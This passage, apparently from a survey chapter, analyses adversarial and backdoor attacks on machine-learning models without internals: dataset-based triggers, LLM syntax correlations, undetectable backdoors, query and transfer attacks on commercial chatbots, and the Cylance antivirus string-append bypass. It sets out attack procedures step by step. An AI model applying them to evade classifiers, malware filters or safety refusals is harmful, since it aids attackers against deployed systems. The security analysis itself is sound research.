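The search through web images needs a model to score the candidates. Another approach is to start with the training data and look for exploitable patterns in it, as Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) do in *Statistical Adversaries*. They use that name for naturally occurring signals in a dataset that act like planted triggers. Earlier attacks that work on many images at once were generally optimised against a particular model. Mandal and colleagues ask whether the dataset's statistics alone are enough to construct a change that causes a chosen error.

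Mandal and colleagues began by analysing ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to certain labels. A search like this turns up many coincidences. For example, testing 100 patterns against 1,000 classes involves 100,000 pairs. Even if no pattern has a real link to any class, about 100 pairs will pass a statistical test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. They therefore applied statistical controls to remove random correlations before trying the remaining signals on any model.

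A correlation that survives these controls is present in the dataset, but a model may not have learned to use it. The researchers therefore intervened on the signals and found that the predictions changed directly and predictably. They also compared the signals with generic image corruptions, such as blurring, which may well cause an error but could lead to almost any wrong prediction. The statistical adversaries had more targeted effects, as one would expect if the models had learned to link them with particular labels.

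The signals also transferred across model architectures, which the researchers take as evidence that some weaknesses come from the dataset rather than from the quirks of one model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It used 100 images to construct triggers that worked on three networks, then tested them on other networks trained on the same data. The triggers remained effective, though one type did slightly worse on three of the networks. Because these triggers were fitted to models, they could have exploited something that networks share for reasons other than their data. Signals taken from the dataset's statistics are therefore stronger evidence that the data are responsible. An attacker with a copy of the training set could also prepare them before accessing the target model.

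### Sentence structure and subject matter

Spurious features in text can be harder to see than a logo. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether language models link a sentence's subject area with its grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech (such as adverb, verb, noun). A model that correctly answers "France" when asked where Paris is located may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

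To control what the models learned, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, covering 17 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or the country a place is in. Each relation had its own sentence pattern. The wording stated only that two things were associated, so the pattern was the clue to the subject, rather than a phrase like "is located in". The researchers then further trained OLMo-2 open language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences.

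The models had to complete the same facts in familiar and unfamiliar patterns. The instruction-tuned versions completed 92–94% of the facts correctly in the pattern associated with the relation, but only 40–51% in a pattern associated with another subject. A reader who understood the sentences would have found both patterns equally easy. The largest model lost as much accuracy as the smallest.

Two variations help separate the effect of the pattern from that of the meaning. In the familiar pattern, replacing key words with their opposites still produced the original answer 90–93% of the time, which is a fault because the sentence no longer expressed the fact. Replacing them with random words of the right grammatical type reduced this to 13–24%. The pattern can therefore override a contradiction, but it does not produce the answer by itself.

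The researchers also tested existing models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. One task was to judge the sentiment of short texts. When synonyms were substituted into its instructions, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% in patterns classed as familiar and 48% in the others, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, partly because only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on the collection, as Shaib and colleagues acknowledge. They also classed a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a near-copy, so this sorting would produce some gap whatever the cause. The study did not include reasoning models.

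In a further experiment, correlations of this kind also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Natural and planted triggers

In these cases, nobody planted the links except researchers measuring their effect. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the link, often by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to 1% or less of the training examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can tell such a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data.

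They support this with two cases from ImageNet. In the first, they pasted generated images of hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on this data were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. This is a backdoor attack, yet a person checking the training set would find plausible, correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats. In the second, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", so an attacker could use the ball like a backdoor trigger. Other researchers found that adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture of another animal similarly makes a model more likely to predict "deer".

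Someone inspecting a training set has only images and labels, so a backdoor trigger looks like any other feature that appears in some images and goes with one label, such as a hat, a background or a rare breed of dog. In classical statistics, an analyst can spot tampered data because they know roughly what clean data should look like, for example a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, so any method that detects backdoors must assume something about the trigger or the data, and it can fail when that assumption is false. For example, a defence that looks for small triggers will miss a hat used as a trigger.

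Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the model's output on other images that contain it. For example, one more photograph of a rare breed helps the model a great deal with that breed, while one more picture containing sky changes its output very little. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, their method will flag the natural feature. They accept this because that feature would have made the better trigger.

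The tennis ball is a better example of a natural trigger than of a spurious feature. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball pasted onto it does contain a tennis ball, and the label "tennis ball" is wrong only because ImageNet's rules allow one label per picture. Antlers, likewise, are part of what a deer looks like. In both cases the attacker adds a core feature of the target class, whereas a hat has nothing to do with being a cat. This difference does not appear in the training data, where all three features predict a label. The claim that triggers and natural features are indistinguishable is about predictive patterns in data, so deciding whether a feature is spurious still requires judging what the label means.

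Some attacks plant a false correlation in natural pictures by changing only their labels. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched the public collections ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear alongside many others, such as jeans, and changed the labels of pictures containing them. If every picture of a table with a pencil on it is labeled "chair", the model learns to associate pencils with that label, and the attacker can later trigger the error by putting a real pencil on a table. Because the pictures are unedited, only someone who checks the labels can see the tampering.

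Inspecting the finished model may not help either. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, in a large class of networks, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that is statistically undetectable even from the full set of weights. The backdoor lets its owner find inputs that are far apart but produce unusually similar outputs, rather than using a logo or an object. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such inputs in a reasonable time.

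An attacker who has planted a trigger knows what to add to an input, but one who relies on a natural correlation has to discover which of the many features in the data the model has learned.

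## Making adversarial perturbations without the model's internals

A perturbation attacker without the weights also has to find out which of the thousands of values in an image to raise and which to lower. The model's answers contain this information, and so do other models trained for similar tasks, so the attacker doesn't need the model's internals, contrary to premise 1. Attackers can estimate the gradient from the model's scores, search by trial and error, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and transfer it to the target.

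### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who doesn't know the weights of the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can recover its gradient exactly from its scores. The attacker submits an image, notes the score, raises one input by 0.02 and submits the image again. If the score rises by 0.0002, that input's weight is 0.0002/0.02 = 0.01, and if it falls by the same amount, the weight is −0.01. Doing this for every input takes 10,001 queries, including the one for the unaltered image. The method also works if the service returns confidences instead of raw scores, unless it rounds them, because the attacker can reverse the logistic function.

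This technique is called finite differences. In a neural network the gradient varies from image to image, so the attacker has to measure it again after every step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, worked out the cost for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values. Their estimate for input i uses two queries, one with the value raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered:

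gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h.

Here f is a loss computed from the returned scores, and eᵢ is an image with a 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. Estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, or about 15 hours at ten queries a second, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same gradient with one backward pass.

ZOO therefore never computes a full gradient. It picks 128 values at random, estimates the gradient for only those, updates them, and then picks another 128. For large images, it begins with coarse noise of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to fit the image. If progress stalls, it switches to finer noise and concentrates on the areas that have changed most. Chen and colleagues report results comparable to those of a leading white-box attack, though ZOO takes longer to run. However, they used an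 h of 0.0001, while the smallest change that an 8-bit image file can record is about 0.004, so someone uploading ordinary files would need a larger h.

Another way to save queries is to change every input at once, in a random pattern. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) does this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. Instead of the loss F at the image itself, NES maximises the average loss over random variations of the image. If u is a pattern of normally distributed noise and σ its strength, the gradient of that average is

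∇ₓ E[F(x + σu)] = E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ,

where E stands for the average over patterns. The right-hand side contains only losses, which the attacker can compute from scores. They submit the image with many different patterns added, multiply each pattern by the loss it produced, and average the results.

The linear classifier shows why this helps. When queries are limited, the attacker can lower the score more by estimating every weight roughly than by measuring a few exactly. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each of the 10,000 inputs to decide whether to raise or lower it, and records how the score changes. One pattern gives almost no information about any single input. But after about 640 patterns, the weighted average has the right sign for about 60% of the inputs, and changing every input by 0.02 accordingly lowers the score by 0.4. If the attacker had used the same queries to test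 inputs one at a time, they would know 640 weights exactly, but changing those inputs by 0.02 would lower the score by only 0.13.

The attacker can use this estimate to run standard projected gradient descent, making a new estimate at every step. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* also covers services that return scores for only some of the classes. A revised version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), adds an attack that needs only a ranked list of labels.

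### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also make changes more or less blindly and keep those that help. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, describe the approach, which in their own version works as follows:

1. Set the change to every value at the limit of the budget, +ε or −ε.
2. Choose an area of the image and reverse the change throughout it.
3. Submit the image, and keep the reversal if the loss has not fallen.
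4. Repeat with other areas, making them smaller as the attack goes on.

The Square Attack, the best-known attack of this type, perturbs randomly placed squares of the image. An attacker loses little by trying only changes of +ε and −ε, because attacks mostly succeed at those limits. For a linear classifier, the best perturbation is always at those limits.

Oe and colleagues tested the Square Attack on 5,000 ImageNet images with ε = 4/255. A standard ResNet-50 image classifier misclassified 47.6% after 100 queries per image and 84.6% after 1,000. Both figures include images that the network got wrong before the attack, so the increase of 37 percentage points is more informative than either figure alone. On a ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations, the extra 900 queries added only 6 points. Replacing the attack's squares with compact patches of similar colour raised the standard network's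 misclassification rate from 84.6% to 87.3%.

Causing one particular error is much harder than causing any error. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) searched in a similar way for thin strokes to draw across a picture. The strokes are plainly visible, so the attack limits the area they cover (nominally 2% here) rather than the change to each pixel. With up to 10,000 queries per image, the attack made a ResNet-50 misclassify 98.4% of ImageNet pictures, but give a wrong answer chosen in advance for only 43.0%. The average number of queries rose from 796 to 7,544, counting each failure as 10,000 queries.

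### When the service returns only a label

A label usually stays the same until the attack has succeeded, so it gives the attacker no sign of progress along the way. Label-only attacks get around this by working backwards from an image that already receives the wrong label. To make a classifier call a car a horse, the attacker starts with a photograph of a horse:

1. Blend the two photographs half and half and submit the result. If the answer is "horse", try a blend with more of the car, and otherwise one with less. Ten queries of this kind locate the point where the answer changes to within a thousandth of the way between the pictures.
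2. From that point, look for a direction that leads closer to the car while the answer remains "horse".
3. Repeat until the image is within the budget of the original car photograph, or the queries run out.

The second step differs between attacks. The Boundary Attack, published by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge in 2018, makes small random changes to the image and keeps those that preserve the wrong label. HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, submits many slightly different copies of the image and records which are still labelled "horse". It then estimates the gradient at the boundary between the classes by adding the directions of the changes that kept the label, subtracting the directions of the others, and averaging the result.

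A label-only attack always has an image that the model mislabels, and it fails when that image is still too different from the original. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to every score succeeded almost every time.

Other information can narrow the gap. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogate models to identify promising search directions. The surrogates made a label-only attack on CLIP more effective, even though they were trained on ImageNet labels and CLIP was trained on captions.

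Label-only attacks also work on object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object they find. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) covered parts of each image to find a small set of pixels that was enough to produce the detection, then altered only those pixels. Many of them lay outside the box, so changing the background could make a cat disappear from the detector's output. When confidence scores were also available, using the same pixel sets to guide the Square Attack cut the share of the image it altered from 98.7% to 7.2%, with a similar success rate.

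### Transferring a perturbation from a surrogate

An attacker who can't query the target can run a white-box attack on a surrogate model and submit the result to the target. The surrogate's gradient only needs to roughly match the target's, but how well the attack transfers depends on the pair of models. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, list three factors from earlier research that affect transfer: the size of the target's gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the loss used to create the attack varies. They argue that a defender can't test a model against every surrogate an attacker might use, and recommend testing against a sample that includes both similar and dissimilar ones.

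Targeted perturbations transfer less readily than untargeted ones, because the two models have to associate the same pattern with the same class. In 2021, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. They made targeted perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet pictures on versions of ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255, and tried them on other models:

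| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 V2 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.9% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Trained to withstand changes of ℓ2 size 0.1 | 84.0% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| Trained to withstand changes of ℓ2 size 1 | 67.0% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 V2 are convolutional networks, like the surrogate, while ViT and this version of CLIP are transformers. A standard surrogate was nearly useless against the transformers. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every standard network, so perturbations that exploit those features work against more models.

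A transfer attacker also has trouble knowing when to stop. In targeted attacks that Suya and colleagues ran against DenseNet-201, the perturbations fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but the success rate on the target kept rising long afterwards, in one case from under 20% to nearly 80%. An attacker who stopped once the surrogates were fooled would have missed most of that gain.

### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

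Developers keep the weights of the leading commercial chatbots secret, but attackers can make perturbations using open image models and transfer them to the chatbots. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They chose a source picture to alter and a target picture whose content they wanted the chatbot to detect in the source. Over 300 steps, they adjusted the source so that its internal representations in five open models would resemble the target's, both for the whole picture and for each region. They computed each step on several copies with different brightness and colour balance to make the result less dependent on those five models.

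They then asked each chatbot to describe the altered picture. GPT-4o compared this description with the chatbot's description of the target picture, and the attack succeeded if GPT-4o rated their similarity at 0.5 or more out of 1. With ε = 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of pictures, the success rate on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 75.0%, ranging from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the researchers tested five newer models, and the success rate averaged 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

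These figures go out of date quickly. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but the same attack averaged 34.8% when Jia and colleagues ran it on their six newer models. Newer models are not always harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more resistant than their GPT-4.1 counterparts, but the attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

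The similarity threshold matters even more. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one, the attack succeeded completely, and all three models described an altered panda as a dog. In another, the descriptions of a bird only shifted towards "metallic or scissor-like features". At a threshold of 0.9, the attack proposed in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3–15% of the time, depending on the model. Transferred perturbations can thus often make a commercial model describe something like the target, but seldom the same scene.

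### Transfer to a malware filter

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much keeping the weights secret would protect a production system. The researchers attacked Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify file types so that each attachment would go to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the wrong scanner examines it. The attack changes only bytes that the file doesn't need in order to work, such as comments, and the researchers measured its size by the number of bytes changed.

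Using the weights Google had published, the researchers could fool Magika in 90% of cases by changing at most 13 bytes. They then assumed the deployed model was secret and trained a substitute with the same architecture on similar files. Changing 10 bytes based on the substitute fooled Magika 35% of the time, compared with 90% using the actual weights. When they designed each change to fool several substitutes at once, the success rate approached the rate achieved with the weights.

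Transfer was harder when the secret model read slightly different parts of each file. The researchers raised success above 90% by training up to 4,096 substitute models. They could reduce the computing needed by first sending the target test files to work out which parts it read. An attacker without the weights could therefore do almost as well as one with them, but only with a large collection of similar files and a lot of computing.

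With Google's permission, the researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail itself, but they used the published weights to do it. This attack is evidence that real attackers sometimes have the model's internals, but it doesn't show that they can succeed without them.

### Whether the altered image survives

An attack that succeeds in an experiment may still fail in practice because an online service may compress the image before classifying it, a detector may flag it, or a person may notice the noise. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested four score-based attacks for all three problems. Each attack altered photographs of cats to make a classifier label them as dogs. The researchers developed one of the attacks, ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates and uses a surrogate model to decide which parts of the image to change.

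| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Detector's performance (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82% |

The ratings come from 127 people who judged images with ε = 0.05. The other tests used 0.1, a generous budget of a tenth of the brightness range. No attack did well on all three tests. The Square Attack is fast, but its large squares are easy for software and people to spot. ECLIPSE is harder to detect, but it needed a median of 8,125 queries per image, which a provider might notice.

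The paper's conclusion reports 89% success for ECLIPSE after compression, which is the share of images that lost less than 0.3 of their confidence. The table counts an image as surviving only if it lost less than 0.05. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the model is more than 50% confident in "dog", so even a modest loss of confidence can restore the right answer.

Transferred perturbations can be much more robust. When Jia and colleagues compressed their images as JPEGs, the average success rate on the six commercial models fell only from 85.5% to 80.3%, on a smaller set of 100 pairs. The strongest of the six filters they tried reduced it to 58.7%. A likely reason is that their attack continues past the first success and optimises the noise to work on several models and under different lighting. The two studies measured survival differently, though, so their figures can't be compared closely.

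### Comparing attackers with different resources

Success rates and query counts are hard to compare because attackers in different studies start with different resources. To sort this out, Suya and colleagues classified 164 attacks that work without the model's internals along four dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Queries before the final attempt, or none |
| Feedback | The label only, scores for the top few classes, or all scores |
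| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the kind of data the target learned from |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Enough to train a useful model, or not |

Many combinations had no attacks. For example, no attack covered the case where the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. This may be the most common case in practice, since anyone can collect images from the web.

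The classification also exposed unfair comparisons. One paper introduced ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates to choose its queries, and reported that it needed an average of 1,242 queries, against 2,317 for the Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried perturbations made on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images where transfer failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with a 100% success rate, so the published ranking had reflected the attackers' resources more than their methods.

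An attack that uses more information can perform worse. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks that used the top class's score with one that used only the label, and the label-only attack mostly performed better. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it and use the label-only method, so the result reflects how little work researchers have done on attacks that use partial scores.

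The same reasoning applies to the weights. Someone who has them can run the model on their own computer and submit as many inputs as they like, without fees, rate limits or monitoring by a provider. They can therefore use every query attack, so they could achieve at least the success rate that an attacker achieves with queries alone.

Nesting matters in practice because the gradient is sometimes misleading. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, examined SABRE, a defence that filters images before classifying them. One version rounded every input to a few levels, which made the gradient zero everywhere. Gradient attacks therefore failed, and the model appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack. When Carlini ignored the rounding while computing the attack, accuracy fell to 0%. Standard advice for testing a defence therefore includes trying at least one attack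 without gradients and one that uses only labels, even when the tester has the weights. AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for the RobustBench ranking, includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

### Where the weights still make a large difference

Premise 1 is false as stated, because attackers can make adversarial perturbations using the target model's scores or labels, or by working on a different model. These methods don't demand much more skill than a white-box attack, since researchers have published code for many of them, including NES and the attack by Jia and colleagues. Having the weights does make an attack more efficient and reliable. An attacker with the weights can compute an exact gradient in one backward pass and check the result privately. Without them, an attacker may need thousands of queries, which the provider can count, or enough computing power to train many substitute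 models.

Access to the weights matters most when the attacker needs a specific wrong answer and can't query the target. In that case, a standard surrogate with a different architecture gives almost no chance of success (0.4% on CLIP), and even the newest transfer attacks on commercial models rarely reproduce the target picture closely. Transfer is also hard when the target was trained to withstand perturbations. Springer and colleagues found that targeted perturbations made on standard networks did not transfer to such targets, even when the perturbations were larger than those used in training.

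An attacker without queries, a pretrained model or data resembling the target's is in a very weak position. Of the 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues knew of only one that succeeded under these conditions.

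## What correlation attacks require in queries, data and knowledge

To mount a correlation attack, an attacker first needs logos or words to try, which have to come from data or from a good guess about what the model learned. The attacker can then query the model to confirm that one of them pushes it towards a class, though an attacker who guesses well enough may need no queries. Premise 2, which says that an attacker needs only queries, leaves out the first step.

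### The cost of the artefact search

When Qraitem and colleagues searched web images for artefacts, they had about 87,000 candidates and no way of knowing in advance which would work. One of their tasks was to sort faces into four age groups, with ten pictures of each group for the search. To find an artefact that makes the model answer "senior", an attacker pastes every candidate onto the 30 pictures from the other three groups:

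87,000 × 30 = 2,610,000 model calls.

At ten queries a second, this takes three days. If a service charged $1 per thousand images, it would cost $2,610. Choosing the best position afterwards adds few queries, because only the strongest artefacts are tested this way. Trying ten of them in nine positions on all 30 pictures takes another 2,700 queries.

The total number of calls grows with the number of classes. A two-class task, such as smiling or not smiling, needs 870,000 calls for each target class, while recognising 211 countries needs about 183 million in total.

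An attacker could avoid most of these calls by screening the candidates first. Trying each one on three pictures and testing only the best 1% on all 30 takes about 287,000 calls, a ninth of the full search. An artefact that works on 80% of pictures would succeed on all three only about half the time, so screening would miss some good ones, but the attacker needs only one.

The search also needs only the label from each query, because an artefact's score is the share of pictures that receive the target label. Perturbation attacks do much worse with labels alone.

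Whether 2.6 million calls is a lot depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. A targeted perturbation attack that spends 10,000 queries on each picture needs far fewer queries for a single picture, but it reaches about the same total at 261 pictures and needs more for each one after that. The artefact can be applied to more pictures without further queries, though it won't work on every one.

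The attacker can also avoid querying the target during the search by using another model. The models that Qraitem and colleagues tested are free to download, and artefacts found on one often work on another. An attacker who took the best 100 artefacts from a downloaded model and tried each on 30 pictures would send the target 3,000 queries instead of millions, and one willing to risk failure could skip this testing and send none.

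To gain this advantage, the attacker needs a large collection of web images, a retrieval model such as CLIP to find the logos, text-recognition software, a surrogate model, and a few labelled pictures like those the target will receive. The attacker must also know which classes the target can output. The claim that an attacker "only needs to know how to query the model" omits most of these requirements.

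For some classes, a person could skip the search because they might quickly think of the same artefacts it found, such as "KID" for child, "Retirement" for senior and "K-POP" for South Korea. But few people would guess that the logo of the Atlanta Hawks basketball team makes a model answer "Boeing".

### Access at discovery and access at use

The artefact search takes substantial resources, but its result is easy to apply. The access needed to find an artefact can therefore differ widely from the access needed to use it, so a statement about what an attack "requires" may hold for only one of these stages.

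An antivirus case from 2019 is a clear example. CylancePROTECT, a product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to score programs from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (Skylight Cyber, 2019), two researchers at an Australian security firm describe how they got malicious programs past it:

1. They obtained the product and turned on detailed logging, which recorded the score of each file. A slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852.
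2. They reverse-engineered the code, working out from the finished program how it operated. It contained a scoring function that they could call from a small program of their own, so they could test as many files as they liked in private.
3. They traced how the product converted a file into 7,000 features. Many of these depended on the file's strings, which are runs of readable text inside a program. The product compared each string with a list in the model's data. The researchers decrypted the list, but it held only hashes (codes computed from the strings), so they couldn't read it.
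4. They found a whitelist of a few dozen families of trusted programs, one of which bore the name of an online game. They guessed that the network might favour text from that game.
5. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and appended them to Mimikatz. The score rose to 999.

Finally, they compared the hashes of the game's strings with the decrypted list and kept only the strings that the model used, which reduced the addition to 60 KB.

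The strings are a spurious feature because they occur in harmless programs but do not make a program harmless. Appending them leaves the malicious code unchanged. The attack is therefore a correlation attack, but its discoverers relied on the model's internals, which such an attacker does not need according to premise 2.

The researchers did not use the internals to compute gradients. They describe themselves as "not AI experts", and their skill was in reverse engineering software. The analysis, attack and write-up took them about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

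Someone with only the product and its log could probably have found the attack through queries, by appending text from popular programs and watching the score. Skylight Cyber later named the game as Rocket League and said that many others, including Fortnite, worked just as well. Knowing the product's internals helped the researchers decide where to look and made the addition much smaller.

Using the attack required no access to the product and almost no skill. After the researchers published the list of strings in September 2019, anyone could append it to a file. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) had already warned that "unsophisticated attackers" could exploit the flaw without rewriting their malware.

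### How well it worked, and whether a whitelist was to blame

Skylight Cyber reported success with the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and with 88.54% of a larger set of 384. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) gives about 84% for the same test, and SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives over 83%. These figures are probably lower because the researchers reached 88.54% by appending the strings several times. The average score in that version was 750, while Vice gives an average equivalent to 630.

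Cylance, the vendor, found a 50% success rate in internal tests, much lower than the reported rate of about 85%. The CERT Coordination Center cited both figures and commented that an attacker would need little effort either way. BlackBerry (2019) denied that this was a "universal bypass", describing it as a way past one component of the product in certain circumstances. "Universal" is too strong, since the attack failed on at least a tenth of the larger set. But the researchers had also run altered files on machines protected by the product, and none of its other components stopped the files.

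Commentators disagreed about the cause. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, an entry reproduced from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes the bypass to a second model whose positive verdicts overrode the first model's. If that were right, the case would provide little evidence about learned correlations, because the flaw would lie in a rule the developers added by hand.

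Skylight Cyber's own account doesn't support this version. According to the researchers, the strings raised the score that the network itself computed. The whitelist could override the network, but only for files that closely resembled a trusted program across thousands of features, and the researchers decided that imitating one was too difficult. They used the whitelist as a clue to what the network favoured, and speculated that the developers had retrained the network to recognise the whitelisted games as harmless, which strengthened the bias.

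Both sides nearly agreed on this when they spoke to Vice. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, blamed the extra weight the scoring gave to whitelisted programs. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, said that in learning the attributes of good files, the model may have "overestimated the goodness" of some. The CERT Coordination Center described the whitelisting design as unusual, but said that over-reliance on specific details is a common weakness of machine learning. The network had learned this correlation, though the unusual design may have made it stronger and easier to find.

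BlackBerry announced a fix three days after the disclosure. The company added checks for tampering to the component that reads files, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. It thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features, but it inferred this from attacks on neural networks in other fields and had not tested the patched product.

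SE Labs, a testing company, tested the fix at BlackBerry's request. BlackBerry reported in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) that the product's machine-learning component had detected every altered file, including some made with techniques other than Skylight's. A day later, Skylight Cyber wrote that its attack still worked on the home edition. Both statements can be true, because SE Labs had tested the business edition. However, the strings were published before home-edition users had a working fix.

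### Perturbations that work on many images

Perturbation attacks can also be expensive to find and cheap to use. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change v that would alter a classifier's answer on most images:

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ r.

Here P is the probability over natural images, and r is the share of images the attacker wants to affect. The attacker starts with v = 0 and goes through a collection of images one at a time. If adding v doesn't yet change an image's label, the attacker computes the smallest further change that would, adds it to v, and brings v back within the budget. The attacker repeats this over the whole collection until v changes enough labels.

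Computing each of those further changes requires the model's gradients, so finding v depends on white-box access, but applying it only requires adding it to an image. The researchers computed v from 10,000 images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and then added it to 50,000 new images. The predicted label changed for between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network.

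A perturbation computed on one of the six networks also changed 39–74% of labels on the other five. An attacker could therefore compute v on a downloaded model and apply it to a target they had never queried. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) points out that such an attacker can alter unseen images in real time, without computing anything for each one.

The artefact is still more useful to an attacker who wants a specific error, because universal perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels that the attacker did not choose.

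Universal perturbations need data as well as gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels with a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class for its 1,000 classes. With 2,000 images the share rises to about 50%, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021). *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) argues that a real attacker may have none of the target's training data, and proposes a way to compute universal perturbations without any.

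Whether correlation attacks are open to more people depends on whether the attacker is discovering an attack or applying a known one. Once someone has published a universal perturbation or a list of strings, applying either takes a few lines of code. Attackers differ more at the discovery stage, where their data, computing power and knowledge of the target can vary widely.

### Getting spam past a filter without querying it

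The best measurements of how far knowledge can replace queries come from spam filters. Spammers have long added "good words", which are typical of legitimate email, to their messages. These words are a spurious feature because they make an advertisement look like ordinary mail without making it any more welcome. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) compared spammers who could test messages on the filter with spammers who could not.

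They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by its counts in spam and legitimate mail. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. Both add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold.

To compare the filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message exceeded the threshold by exactly 1. Adding a good word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and 100 such words would get half of the blocked spam through. They measured how hard an attack is by the number of words needed to get that half through.

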